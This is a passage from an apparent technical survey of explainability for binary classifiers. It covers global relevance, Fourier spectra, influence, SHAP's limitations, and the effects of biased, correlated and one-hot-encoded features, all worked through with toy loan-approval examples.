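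The sets are easy to interpret. For Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, the best three features are education, marital status and whether the person has capital gains. For tic-tac-toe, they are the centre square and two of the corners. The centre lies on four winning lines, each corner on three, and each square in the middle of a side on two.

The spectral explainer found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and greedy selection in 211. This difference is less impressive than it looks. The relevance of greedy selection's sets was never more than 0.018 below the best possible, compared with 0.004 for the spectral explainer. Greedy selection also took a fraction of a second, while the spectral explainer needed between 4 and 41 minutes for sets of five. (With about 60 features it took hours, and no feature passed the threshold.)

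Some of greedy selection's misses must also come from sampling noise rather than interactions. For 21 of the 45 combinations of dataset and set size, it returned different sets in different runs on the same network. An exact greedy method would return the same set every time, apart from ties. With 5,000 inputs, the standard error of each estimate can be as large as 0.007, enough to reverse the order of two similar features. Using a hundred times as many inputs would reduce this to 0.0007 and would usually still take fewer queries than the spectral explainer. The spectral explainer returned the same set in every run, so its 24 misses come from four combinations, each of which it got slightly wrong six times.

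Greedy selection with a larger sample seems the sensible default for networks like these. The spectral explainer is worth the extra work if an investigator has reason to suspect a strong interaction between features that have little influence individually.

### Why global explanations can be easier to find than local ones

In their 2026 paper, Bassan and colleagues instead fix a required relevance, such as 0.85, and look for a minimal set of features that reaches it, meaning a set that would fall short if any feature were removed. Their method starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose loss reduces the relevance least, stopping when any further removal would take it below the requirement. For the bank, it could remove debt first, which leaves a relevance of 0.875. Removing the guarantor as well would lower it to 0.8125, so the method stops at income and guarantor.

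This works because global relevance never falls when we add a feature. If removing any single feature from a set makes it fall short, removing several can't do better. The proof looks at a group of inputs that agree on K. If the classifier approves a fraction p of the group, two random members get the same label with probability p² + (1 − p)². A new binary feature splits the group into shares P1 and P0, with approval rates g1 and g0. The probability of agreement within the group then rises by

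2·P1·P0·(g1 − g0)²,

which can't be negative. For applicants with high incomes, adding debt gives 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × (1 − 1/2)² = 1/8. For those with low incomes it gives zero, so the average gain is 1/16, as before.

Local relevance, by contrast, can fall when a feature is added to the explanation. For a given applicant, it measures how often applicants who share the chosen features get the same label. The applicant in row 4 of the loan table has a high income, high debt and no guarantor, and is denied a loan. The bank denies 5/8 of all applicants but only 1/4 of those with high incomes, so adding income to an empty explanation lowers its local relevance from 0.625 to 0.25. A method that removes one feature at a time can therefore stop too early, since removing two features might keep local relevance high enough even when removing one does not.

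The results of the 2026 paper depend on different assumptions about the distribution:

| Result for global relevance | Distribution |
|---|---|
| It never falls as features are added | Any |
| It is supermodular | Independent features |
| A fast method finds a minimal set for a decision tree | Any that allows fast calculation of relevance, such as one with independent features |
| A fast method finds a minimal set for any model that makes predictions quickly | The records of a fixed dataset |

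"Fast" here means running in time at most a fixed power of the problem's size. The local version of the third problem is NP-hard even under the uniform distribution, and the local version of the fourth is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. No fast method exists for either unless P = NP.

The second result requires the features to be independent. Bassan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that copies one feature and ignores another correlated with it. The ignored feature raises the relevance by 0.08 on its own, but by nothing once we know the copied feature. Its contribution shrinks as the set grows, which supermodularity rules out.

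For datasets, the contrast between local and global comes partly from using different inputs. The global method only compares existing records, while the proof that the local problem is hard uses new inputs that combine some of an applicant's features with the remaining features of a record. There are exponentially many such combinations. Over the whole input space, the global problem is also hard for neural networks. In 2024, Bassan and colleagues showed that calculating the relevance exactly under the uniform distribution is #P-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. The local calculation is equally hard. We can still use queries to estimate the relevance of a given set, with no more pairs of inputs than we need to estimate an influence.

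A minimal set is also not always the smallest. If we require a relevance of only 0.6, debt and guarantor form a minimal set, because together they reach 0.625 and either alone reaches only 0.5625. But income alone is a smaller set that meets the requirement, with a relevance of 0.8125. The strict explanation is unique, but there can be many minimal sets. In a majority vote of 21 features, all sets of the same size have the same relevance, so a suitable requirement makes all 352,716 sets of 11 features minimal.

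Finding the smallest set is harder, but the 2026 paper bounds how much larger a greedy solution can be when the features are independent and the dataset is fixed. The proof assumes that the classifier doesn't use a feature that adds nothing on its own. This is false for a parity of two features, where neither adds anything without the other. The bound is therefore little evidence that greedy selection can handle the kind of interaction that made it fail in the Synergy Trap.

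### Relevance on a dataset

Koriche and Bounia object that a dataset covers only a negligible part of a large input space, so an explanation based on the dataset may miss interactions that appear elsewhere. The 1,000 records in the Credit-G dataset cover at most 0.1% of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of its 20 binary features. The objection is weaker for Adult, which has 48,842 records and only 2,048 possible combinations.

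A small dataset can also make a set of features seem to explain more of the classifier's behaviour than it does. If no two records agree on all the features in K, each record can be compared only with itself, and the relevance of K is 1 whatever the classifier does. For example, a column of unique record numbers would have relevance 1 even if the classifier did not use it.

An investigator who can query the classifier can avoid this by drawing as many new inputs as they need for each combination of values in K, but they have to choose a distribution to draw from. Koriche and Bounia chose one that gives every combination a positive probability, including combinations that no real applicant has.

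## What do these summaries hide even when every feature is binary?

Influence and Fourier analysis work best when features are binary, independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Even then, different classifiers can have the same few summary numbers. Of the 256 possible classifiers on three binary features, 64 give every feature an influence of 1/2.

Two of the 64 are majority vote and the switching rule "if x1 then follow x2, otherwise follow x3". In a loan decision, x1 = +1 could mean that the applicant wants a large loan, x2 = +1 that their income is high, and x3 = +1 that they have always repaid on time. A bank that uses the switching rule looks only at income for large loans and only at the repayment record for small ones.

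In a majority vote, each feature determines the label when the other two disagree, which happens for half of all inputs. Under the switching rule, income matters for the half of applicants who want large loans, and the repayment record matters for the other half. Loan size matters when income and repayment record disagree, which also happens for half of all inputs.

### The same influences, different spectra

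The Fourier coefficients distinguish the two rules. A majority vote matches each single feature on 3/4 of inputs (a coefficient of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2) and x1x2x3 on only 1/4 (a coefficient of −1/2). Pairs have coefficients of zero, because reversing all three features reverses the vote but not the product of two. This gives the expansion we saw earlier:

majority = 1/2·x1 + 1/2·x2 + 1/2·x3 − 1/2·x1x2x3.

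For the switching rule, (1 + x1)/2 is 1 for large loans and 0 for small ones, and (1 − x1)/2 is the reverse. Therefore

switch = (1 + x1)/2 · x2 + (1 − x1)/2 · x3 = 1/2·x2 + 1/2·x3 + 1/2·x1x2 − 1/2·x1x3.

| | Majority vote | Switching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Influences of x1, x2, x3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Degree-1 coefficients | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Energy at degrees 1, 2, 3 | 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
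| Global relevance of x1 alone | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Global relevance of any two features | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Loan size has no degree-1 effect under the switching rule because its effects cancel. Asking for a large loan helps applicants with a high income and a poor record, and hurts those with a low income and a good record by the same amount.

Influence and the degree-1 coefficient together show how often a feature pushes each way. Suppose that changing feature i from −1 to +1 turns denial into approval for a share p of inputs, and approval into denial for a share q. The influence is p + q and the degree-1 coefficient is p − q, so

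p = (Inf_i + f̂({i}))/2 and q = (Inf_i − f̂({i}))/2.

For x1, p is 1/2 and q is 0 in the majority vote, but both are 1/4 under the switching rule. These two numbers require no extra queries, since the investigator only has to note the direction of each change while estimating the influence.

### What squaring hides

Now suppose another bank does the opposite, looking at the repayment record for large loans and at income for small ones. Its expansion is

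1/2·x2 + 1/2·x3 − 1/2·x1x2 + 1/2·x1x3.

The two banks' coefficients differ only in the signs of the two interactions. Influence, global relevance and noise stability all depend on squared coefficients, so they are identical for the two banks. The degree-1 coefficients are also the same, so p and q are too. Yet the banks make opposite decisions whenever income and record disagree, which is half the time. An applicant for a large loan can learn whether income or record matters from the signed interactions, but not from the other numbers.

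### What averaging hides

Suppose a third bank approves applicants with a good credit score (x9 = +1) and denies the rest. But if an applicant has seven other characteristics (x1 to x7 are all +1), the bank ignores the score and approves them only if they have a guarantor (x8 = +1). Under the uniform distribution, one applicant in 128 belongs to this group. The guarantor decides the label for everyone in the group and nobody else, so its influence is 1/128, or about 0.008, and the credit score's is 127/128. The explanation "the bank goes by the credit score" is right for 99.6% of applicants but only half of the group.

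The spectrum also hides the group. To confine the guarantor's effect to the group, the expansion multiplies it by (1 + x1)/2 · … · (1 + x7)/2. This product is a sum of 128 parities, so the guarantor appears in 128 terms, each with a coefficient of 1/128. A search for coefficients of at least 0.1 would find none of them. An explanation with every parity of at most two features would include eight of these terms, which together give the guarantor only a sixteenth of its true effect within the group.

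The queries behind the average can still reveal the group. An investigator who tests 18,400 pairs, enough to estimate an influence to within 0.01, should see the guarantor change the label about 144 times. If the investigator has kept the pairs, they can notice that all of these applicants share the same seven characteristics, and then test the group directly by fixing those seven features at +1. A much smaller group would probably not appear in the sample at all.

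### Simple, exact and the same for every input

Some loss is unavoidable. We might want an explanation to belong to a chosen class of simple functions, to be the same function for every input, and to give the classifier's exact output for the input it explains. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can provide all three properties for a classifier f outside the simple class. If one function g is exact for every input, then g(x) = f(x) for all x, so g is the classifier itself, which is not in the simple class.

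An explanation can be simple, exact, and the same for every input, but only two of these at once. SHAP values are simple and add up exactly for one input, but they change from input to input. The classifier itself is exact and the same for every input, but too complicated to read. A short list of Fourier coefficients is simple and the same for every input, but inexact.

The paper shows why explanations that change from patient to patient are a problem, using a system that recommends four units of insulin for a diabetic patient with three positive tests, A, B and C. The system explains the dose by giving the tests weights of 1, 1 and 2. A doctor relying on these weights would expect a patient with only A and B positive to need two units, but the system recommends three and gives A and B weights of 1.5 each.

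The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't show how large the error must be. It also depends on what we count as simple. The theorem applies to every classifier that uses at least two features if only additive functions are simple, but if any one-sentence rule counts, the original bank's rule about income, debt and guarantors is its own explanation.

A second theorem in the paper quantifies the trade-off. If we divide the inputs into regions and give each region its own explanation, the errors of these explanations plus their distances from the average explanation add up to at least the error of the best single explanation. For the original bank, the best single additive explanation has a root-mean-square error of 0.5, so regional additive explanations with a smaller total error must differ from one another.

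### What a truthful explanation leaves out

Zhang and colleagues propose giving up exactness only in part. They choose a set C of parities that a reader can understand, such as all those of at most two features. An explanation g built from these parities is *truthful* if its coefficient for every parity in C equals the classifier's. It leaves out all other parities. The mean squared error of g is

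Σ_{S in C} ( f̂(S) − ĝ(S) )² + Σ_{S not in C} f̂(S)².

The first sum is the truthful gap, which is zero for a truthful explanation. The second sum is the energy outside C, which no explanation built from C can reduce. For the original bank, let C contain the parities of degree 0 and 1. The explanation "approve if income is high", or g = x1, has a truthful gap of 1/4 and a total error of 1/2. The truthful explanation is the additive approximation from earlier, which has a truthful gap of 0 and a total error of 1/4.

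A truthful explanation can mislead even when its coefficients are correct. With the same C, the truthful explanation of the switching rule is 1/2·x2 + 1/2·x3. A reader could easily conclude from this that loan size makes no difference, when it decides half of all cases. Any truthful explanation should therefore be accompanied by the energy outside C, which is 1/2 here, so that readers can see that something important is missing.

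Zhang and colleagues hid parts of a text or photograph and compared the neural network's output with the output each explanation predicted. The parts were words in short film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), sentences in longer ones (IMDb), or 16 segments of a photograph (ImageNet). The table gives the root-mean-square error when any number of parts may be hidden. Harmonica is the regression method described earlier, LIME fits an additive function, and Faith-Shap extends Shapley values to pairs.

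| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonica, up to three parts per term | 0.092 | 0.048 | 0.157 |
| Harmonica, up to two parts per term | 0.099 | 0.052 | 0.169 |
| Faith-Shap, up to two parts per term | 0.162 | 0.074 | 0.210 |
| LIME | 0.132 | 0.089 | 0.326 |
| SHAP | 0.214 | 0.167 | 0.312 |

Harmonica's error is about a quarter to a half of SHAP's, partly because Harmonica can include interactions and directly minimises this kind of error, whereas SHAP does neither.

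The paper's headline result is an error up to 31.8 times lower when at most one segment is hidden. It comes from a variant that fits nine different explanations to different versions of the same photograph, and so loses some consistency. In the text, the comparison is with Integrated Gradients, but the reported errors match this ratio only for Integrated Hessians, by far the least accurate method in that test. The variant's error is about 5.4 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients and 2.8 times lower than SHAP's.

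All these results are about removing features from a single input. The value x_i = +1 means that part i of one particular review is still there, and "the same for every input" means the same for all versions of that review. Another review gets new coefficients, so the experiments are not evidence that a short list of coefficients can describe a network over a whole distribution of reviews.

### How Shapley values divide up the spectrum

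SHAP values explain the output for one input x*. For a set of features S, let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep their values from x* and the others are random. As in the Shapley–Shubik index, the features join S one at a time in random order, and a feature's SHAP value is the average change in v when it joins.

Under the uniform distribution, v(S) is the sum of f̂(T)·χ_T(x*) over all sets T inside S. The term for T thus enters the sum when the last of its features joins. Each feature in T is equally likely to be last, so they share the term equally:

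SHAP value of i = Σ_{T containing i} f̂(T)·χ_T(x*) / |T|.

For the refused applicant in row 4 of the loan table, with a high income, high debt and no guarantor, this gives about +0.42 for income and −0.58 each for debt and the guarantor. SHAP values always sum to the output minus the average output, which here is −1 − (−0.25) = −0.75.

*SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) uses a more general version of this formula that compares x* with each record in a background dataset. A parity has different values for the two records only if they differ in an odd number of its features, and the features that differ then share the change equally. The calculation takes time proportional to n·|D|·k, where n is the number of features, |D| is the size of the background dataset and k is the number of non-zero coefficients. This avoids summing over exponentially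 many sets.

The method first finds the spectrum, once per model. For a collection of T decision trees of depth d, the spectrum is exact and has at most on the order of T·4^d non-zero coefficients. For neural networks, it is approximate. On four datasets with 13 to 236 binary features, the method was 10 to 10,000 times faster than an improved version of the standard sampling method.

Practitioners usually average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over the data to get a global score, and discard features with low scores, as *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes. This score does distinguish our two rules. All three features score 1/2 in the majority vote, but the size of the loan scores only 1/4 under the switching rule. But the score shrinks for features that act in large groups. In a parity of ten features, each has an influence of 1 but a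 SHAP value of only +0.1 or −0.1.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare SHAP values with sufficient sets for a single input. A set of features is sufficient for an input if fixing their values guarantees the label, whatever the other features are. They call a feature relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. (This is a yes-or-no property of one feature for one input, unlike global relevance.)

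One of their examples is the switching rule. For an applicant who has a high income and a good record and wants a large loan, fixing loan size and income guarantees approval, and so does fixing income and record. All three features are therefore relevant, but the SHAP value of loan size is zero.

In another example, the label is 1 if exactly two of the first three features are 1 and the fourth is also 1, and 0 otherwise. If all four features are 1, the first three are enough to make the label 0, so the fourth is irrelevant. Yet the fourth has the largest SHAP value in absolute terms, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. Its SHAP value reflects a real difference in averages, because learning that the fourth feature is 1 doubles the chance of a label of 1 from 3/16 to 3/8. But the value is misleading if read as a reason for this particular label.

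Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such cases exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features, but they don't show that these cases are common. For the simplest failure, an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score, their lower bound is only about one in 256 classifiers with four features, and a smaller share with more features. They call their bounds loose, so the true share may be much higher.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a corrected score. It replaces the average v(S) with 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, and is zero for irrelevant features and only for them. For the applicant above, income scores 2/3, and loan size and record each score 1/6. The researchers compared the five highest-ranked features under the two scores on 11 datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no overlap.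 The average was below 0.6 on nine datasets and zero on images of handwritten digits, but 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers.

The corrected score requires checking whether a set of features is sufficient, which is hard for complex models. For these models, the method checks only a sample of inputs, and its guarantee covers only that sample. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can take exponentially many checks, even for a network that adds up parts with only a few features each. The definition of relevance is also as strict as the global sufficient reason in the first section, since a feature may be relevant because of a single unusual combination of the others.

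### Does influence avoid this failure?

Under the uniform distribution, a feature has zero influence exactly when the classifier ignores it, and the same is true of its average absolute SHAP value. A feature's SHAP values are zero for every input only if every coefficient f̂(T) with T containing that feature is zero. In the four-feature example, the classifier does use the fourth feature for other inputs, and all four features have an influence of 3/8. SHAP's failures arise in explanations of single inputs, which influence doesn't provide.

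Influence can fail in the same way if we use it to explain a single decision anyway. Suppose an applicant in the bank's exceptional group has a good credit score but no guarantor. The bank denies the loan, and the only minimal sufficient set consists of the seven characteristics and the missing guarantor. The credit score is irrelevant to this decision, but its influence is 127 times that of the guarantor.

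Flipping one feature of the applicant's own record is safer. If the flip changes the label, every sufficient set contains that feature, so the feature is relevant. The test can still miss relevant features when an applicant has more than one sufficient reason for the decision. In row 8 of the original loan table, a low income is enough for denial, and so is high debt without a guarantor. All three features are relevant, but no single flip changes the label, so this applicant adds nothing to the influence of any feature.

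## What goes wrong when features are biased or depend on one another?

Most of the calculations so far treat the features as independent fair coin flips. In real data, one value of a feature is often much more common than the other. The theory can allow for this, but influence then splits into two measures, which may give different results. Dependence between features causes more trouble, because flipping one feature can create impossible inputs, such as the pregnant man mentioned earlier.

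### When one value is more common

Suppose feature i is +1 with probability p, independently of the other features. Unless p is 1/2, x_i no longer averages zero, so the Fourier expansion replaces it with

φ_i = (x_i − μ_i)/σ_i, where μ_i = 2p − 1 and σ_i = 2√(p(1 − p)).

These are the feature's mean and standard deviation. Products of the φ's have the two properties that parities had before, so the energies still add up to 1. But the energy of the sets that contain feature i no longer equals the probability that a flip changes the label. Chang (2025), in *A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions*, derives the relation

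energy of the sets containing i = 4p(1 − p) · Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x^(i)) ].

The energy of feature i is the average variance of the label when all the other features are held fixed. If feature i makes no difference at a given setting of the others, the variance there is zero. If it does make a difference, one label has probability p and the other 1 − p, so the variance is 4p(1 − p). The energy is also twice the probability that the label changes when we *redraw* feature i at random, which often returns the old value.

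Papers define influence differently. Chang and *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (2020) use the flip probability, while *Concentration on the Boolean hypercube via pathwise stochastic analysis* (2019) includes the factor 4p(1 − p). We keep using "influence" for the flip probability.

For the parity x1x2, where x1 is evenly split and x2 is +1 with probability 0.9, both features have an influence of 1. The energy is 1 for the first feature but only 0.36 for the second. With more features, the two measures can rank them in opposite orders. Suppose 95% of the original bank's applicants have high incomes, while debt and guarantors remain evenly split.

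| Feature | Probability of +1 | Influence | Energy of the sets containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Debt | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Guarantor | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

Income has the most influence, because changing it would alter the decision for three quarters of applicants. But applicants rarely differ in income, so it explains few of the differences between their decisions and has the least energy. Global relevance shows the same pattern as energy. Debt and guarantor are the most relevant pair of features, with a relevance of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for income and debt. A two-feature explanation would therefore omit income, even though this bank never lends to anyone with a low income. Influence is the better measure here for studying the bank's rule, while energy is better for studying why these particular applicants got different decisions.

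Bias also spreads out the spectrum. If both features of x1x2 are +1 with probability 0.9, the energy at degree 2 falls from 1 to 0.13, and the rest moves to the single features and the constant. For a parity of ten such features, the largest coefficient is only about 0.11. Chang proves that some spreading is unavoidable. When all the features have the same bias, the entropy of the spectrum, which measures how evenly the energy is distributed, has a lower bound that increases with the features' influences. Parities attain this bound.

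### People who are over 31 and under 25

For their COMPAS network, Koriche and Bounia found that the best three-feature explanation consists of the tests "age over 31", "more than two prior offences" and "age category: less than 25". The two age tests are useful together because they divide people into three groups: under 25, 25 to 31, and over 31. But two yes-or-no features have four combinations, and one of these never occurs, since nobody is both over 31 and under 25.

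The relevance calculation includes such people anyway, because it treats the features as independent. If half of the defendants are over 31 and a fifth are under 25, one in ten simulated defendants is both. The network also labels these defendants, although no training example shows what their labels should be. The reported relevance error averages over them, so the error for real defendants could be higher or lower than reported.

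Influence has the same problem even if we start from real records. Flipping "less than 25" for a 40-year-old creates a record that no real defendant could have, and if the label changes, that change counts towards the feature's influence.

Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that a product distribution misses the dependencies in real data. They suggest using a Bayesian network, which describes the probability of each feature given a few of the others. Heidari and Khardon have extended the search for large coefficients to such distributions for binary features, but nobody has yet turned this into a method for global explanations.

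### Parities for correlated features

Ferrere and colleagues change the parities to fit the distribution. For a set S, let p_S(x) be the probability that a random input has the same values as x on the features in S. The scaled parity is

ψ_S(x) = χ_S(x) / ( 2^|S| · p_S(x) ).

Under the uniform distribution, p_S(x) is 1/2^|S|, so this is the ordinary parity. Otherwise, rare combinations get larger values.

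Dividing by p_S makes the product of ψ_S and g average to zero for any function g that uses only some of the features in S. The average weights each combination of values by p_S, which cancels the p_S in the denominator and leaves a plain sum of χ_S·g over all combinations. If we fix the features that g uses, χ_S equals +1 and −1 equally often as the remaining features vary, so the sum is zero. An interaction term therefore contains nothing that a smaller subset of its features could explain.

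If every input has positive probability, every classifier has exactly one expansion in scaled parities. This is because there are 2^n scaled parities, as many as there are inputs, and Ferrere and colleagues prove that none is a weighted sum of the others. A feature the classifier doesn't use therefore appears in none of the expansion's terms. For example, a classifier that ignores debt has an expansion without debt, which must be its only expansion.

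However, the terms for two different features can be correlated with each other. Suppose a bank approves only applicants with both a high income and low debt. Each is true of half the applicants, and the two features have the same sign for 80% of them, which is a correlation of 0.6. The expansion is

f = −0.2 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.32ψ_12,

where ψ_12 is 0.625 if the signs match and −2.5 if they don't. The average squares of the four terms are 0.04, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to only 0.70. The average of f² is still 1. The missing 0.30 comes from multiplying the income term by the debt term, and it belongs to neither feature alone. With a correlation of −0.6, the four squares would add up to 1.30. We can no longer read a squared term as a share of the classifier's behaviour, and the formulas for influence and relevance that rely on such shares fail.

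Estimation becomes harder too. Averaging f·ψ_S over random inputs gives a mixture of several coefficients, so we have to solve for them together. Scaled parities can also be very large. If a pair of values occurs for one applicant in a thousand, ψ for that pair has magnitude 250, so a few such records can dominate the estimate.

### One-hot encoding

The expansion stops being unique if some inputs are impossible, as happens with one-hot encoding, which replaces a multi-valued feature with one yes-or-no feature for each value. For example, an applicant's profession becomes "nurse", "teacher" and "driver", exactly one of which is true. Only three of the eight combinations occur, but there are still eight scaled parities, so infinitely many weighted sums of them give the same labels. For every real applicant, a rule that approves only nurses gives the same result as a rule that rejects only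 teachers and drivers. The cancellation that separated interactions from single features also fails, because some of the combinations it needs are missing.

Ferrere and colleagues choose among the possible expansions by regression. They keep only sets of at most k features, with k = 1 or 2 in the experiments, and minimise

average squared error + α·( λ·Σ|β_S| + (1 − λ)/2 · Σβ_S² ),

where β_S is the coefficient of ψ_S. This penalty, called the Elastic Net, adds a penalty on squares to Harmonica's ℓ1 penalty, which ensures a single solution.

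This solution depends partly on the penalty. Suppose the data contain two identical copies of an evenly split feature, and the classifier's output equals the first copy. Coefficients of 1 and 0 fit perfectly, as do 1/2 and 1/2. Both pairs have the same ℓ1 penalty, but the second has a smaller sum of squares, so the Elastic Net gives half the credit to a feature that the classifier doesn't use. Leaving out larger interactions can also give credit to unused features, because their terms may be correlated with the missing ones. Ferrere and colleagues call the method a heuristic and say that choosing a best expansion remains an open problem.

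The expansions were tested on models for six datasets with between 13 and 233 binary features. They accounted for 66% to 100% of the variance in the models' outputs, which were predicted numbers or probabilities rather than labels. An additive expansion was practically perfect for a model of mushrooms, while an expansion with terms of up to two features left a third of the variance unexplained for models of a protein called GB1.

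The researchers also compared the resulting feature scores with SHAP's. On all six datasets, the ten highest global scores for tree-based models were very close to those from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees. For neural networks, they compared scores for single predictions with those from two other versions of SHAP. These were also similar, but on most datasets the researchers checked only one input.

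They also compared their method with TreeHFD, Bénard's algorithm for estimating the Hoeffding decomposition of tree-based models. The two agreed closely, but the comparison used only the Entacmaea dataset, which contains each of the 2^13 combinations of its 13 features exactly once. Its features are therefore independent, and the scaled parities are ordinary parities. The agreement is a useful check of the calculations, but it doesn't show how well either method handles dependent features.

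### Energies that depend on the order of the features

We can make the energies add up again by using a different set of functions. *Finding Relevant Information via a Discrete Fourier Expansion* (Heidari, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) starts with products of the φ's and puts the sets of features in a fixed order: the empty set, {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, {3} and so on. It then applies the Gram–Schmidt process, which subtracts from each function whatever the earlier functions predict and rescales the remainder to have an average square of 1. If nothing remains, the function is dropped. The resulting functions are uncorrelated, so each coefficient is again a single average and Parseval's identity holds for any distribution, even one with impossible inputs.

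However, the results depend on the order of the features, as the paper acknowledges. Consider the bank that requires a high income and low debt, where the two features have a correlation of 0.6. With income numbered first, the first Gram–Schmidt function is x1 and the second is (x2 − 0.6x1)/0.8. If we number debt first instead, the two features swap roles.

| Part of the classifier | Scaled parities | Gram–Schmidt, income first | Gram–Schmidt, debt first |
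|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Income | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Debt | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Income and debt together | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |

The rule treats income and debt identically, yet whichever comes first gets four times as much energy. The first feature's energy includes everything it can predict, even what it predicts only through its correlation with the second. As a result, even a feature the classifier doesn't use can have nonzero energy. For a classifier that copies income, debt would have an energy of 0.36 if it came first and zero if it came second.

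This matters less for the task Heidari and colleagues were addressing, which was to choose a few features that predict a label well. For example, if a third feature always equals the product of the first two, its functions vanish and the method discards it as redundant, which doesn't make predictions any worse. But if the classifier uses only the third feature, the expansion attributes the classifier's decisions to an interaction between the first two, which misrepresents how the classifier works.

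### Influence for groups of features

Another approach is to specify in advance which features belong together. *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems* (Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez, 2024) extends the measure χ of Datta and colleagues to grouped features. To find a feature's influence, the extended measure counts label changes only among records in which the members of every other group move together. Two axioms about groups, added to the original three, determine the measure up to a constant factor. For binary features and complete data, it equals the Banzhaf–Owen value, which game theorists use for voters who belong to parties or other blocs.

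One of their examples is a vote in which four features have weights of 1, 1, 4 and 3 and approval requires 6.

| Groups | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 3 with 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 2 with 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

If features 3 and 4 always have the same value, they contribute 7 or 0 in total, so features 1 and 2 can never change the result. If features 2 and 3 always have the same value, they contribute 5 or 0 in total, and feature 1 decides the result whenever they contribute 5 and feature 4 contributes 0.

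The influences of features 3 and 4 stay the same when we group them with each other, because a feature can still change independently of the others in its group. Grouping the two COMPAS age tests would therefore remove impossible defendants from the calculation for prior offences, but not from the calculations for the age tests. When we calculate a feature's influence, the measure also treats the features within any other group as perfectly tied, which is too strong an assumption for features with a correlation of 0.6.

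The choice of groups can greatly change a feature's measured influence. Davila-Pena and colleagues applied the measure to a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that predicted deaths in 17,565 records of people in car crashes. Speed had an influence of 0.43 without groups, 0.64 with groups chosen by hand and 0.03 with groups from a clustering algorithm. The ranking was more stable than these values, with speed and whether the collision was frontal remaining the top two features each time.

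### All inputs, or only those that occur?

A dispute about what an explanation should describe underlies these methods. It is clearest for the two versions of SHAP in the body mass index experiment by Chen and colleagues. The conditional version accounts for correlations when it fills in unknown features, and the marginal (or interventional) version ignores them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree in general only if the features are independent.

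Suppose income and debt again have a correlation of 0.6, and a classifier copies income and does not use debt. For an applicant with a high income and low debt, marginal SHAP gives 1 to income and 0 to debt. Conditional SHAP gives 0.7 to income and 0.3 to debt, because low debt makes a high income more likely.

The main argument for describing the function on all inputs is that the description assigns no influence to features the model doesn't use. The description also remains useful if the population changes. If the bank expands into a region where income and debt are unrelated, debt will stop predicting the bank's decisions, but the rule will be the same.

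There are also practical arguments for the version that assumes independence. The conditional version needs an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that errors in this estimate carry over into the explanation. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), for example, fills in unknown features from the training records that are nearest on the known ones, but for an unusual applicant the nearest records may not be very similar. According to *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), practitioners widely use the version that assumes independence. In a study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a version that draws every unknown feature separately as the clearest, though a clear explanation can still be wrong.

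One reason to use only inputs that occur is that labels on impossible inputs affect nobody. Training barely constrains these labels, so they may be arbitrary. Suppose a bank's records contain the same income feature twice. One model outputs the value of the first version, another outputs the value of the second, and a third approves only if both are +1. All three make the same decision about every real applicant, but the influences of the two versions are 1 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 1 in the second, and 1/2 and 1/2 in the third. A bank could also make a feature look unimportant by changing its model's labels on impossible inputs, without changing any real decision.

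But restricting influence to real inputs can also fail. Suppose the data includes two versions of income, each of which determines the other. If we redraw one while keeping the other fixed, the redrawn value can never change, so both versions have zero influence even though income decides every case. To measure the influence of income, we have to change both versions together.

When features are logically connected, the best solution is to change the underlying fact and recalculate every feature that depends on it. Changing a defendant's age from 40 to 22 alters both age tests, and changing a nurse into a teacher alters two one-hot features. Every input is then logically possible, which resolves much of the dispute. Correlated features such as income and debt need different treatment. Some applicants have both high incomes and high debts, and the bank's decisions about them matter, so there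 is no reason to exclude them. An investigator can start from real applicants' records, flip one feature at a time, and report separately any label changes that occur only for combinations absent from the data.

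## What is lost when features are continuous?

We measure the influence of a binary feature by flipping it, but a number such as a credit score has no opposite value. We could change it to any other score, draw a new score at random, or move it by a small amount. These changes give different measures of influence, which can disagree widely even for a very simple classifier.

Suppose a bank looks only at an applicant's credit score x and approves them if x exceeds 0.9. Scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the bank approves 10% of applicants.

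### Rival measures of influence

The *possible-change influence* is the probability that at least one other value of the feature would change the label. Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Katznelson and Linial introduced it in 1992. For the bank it is 1, because any applicant would be approved with a high enough score and denied with a low enough one.

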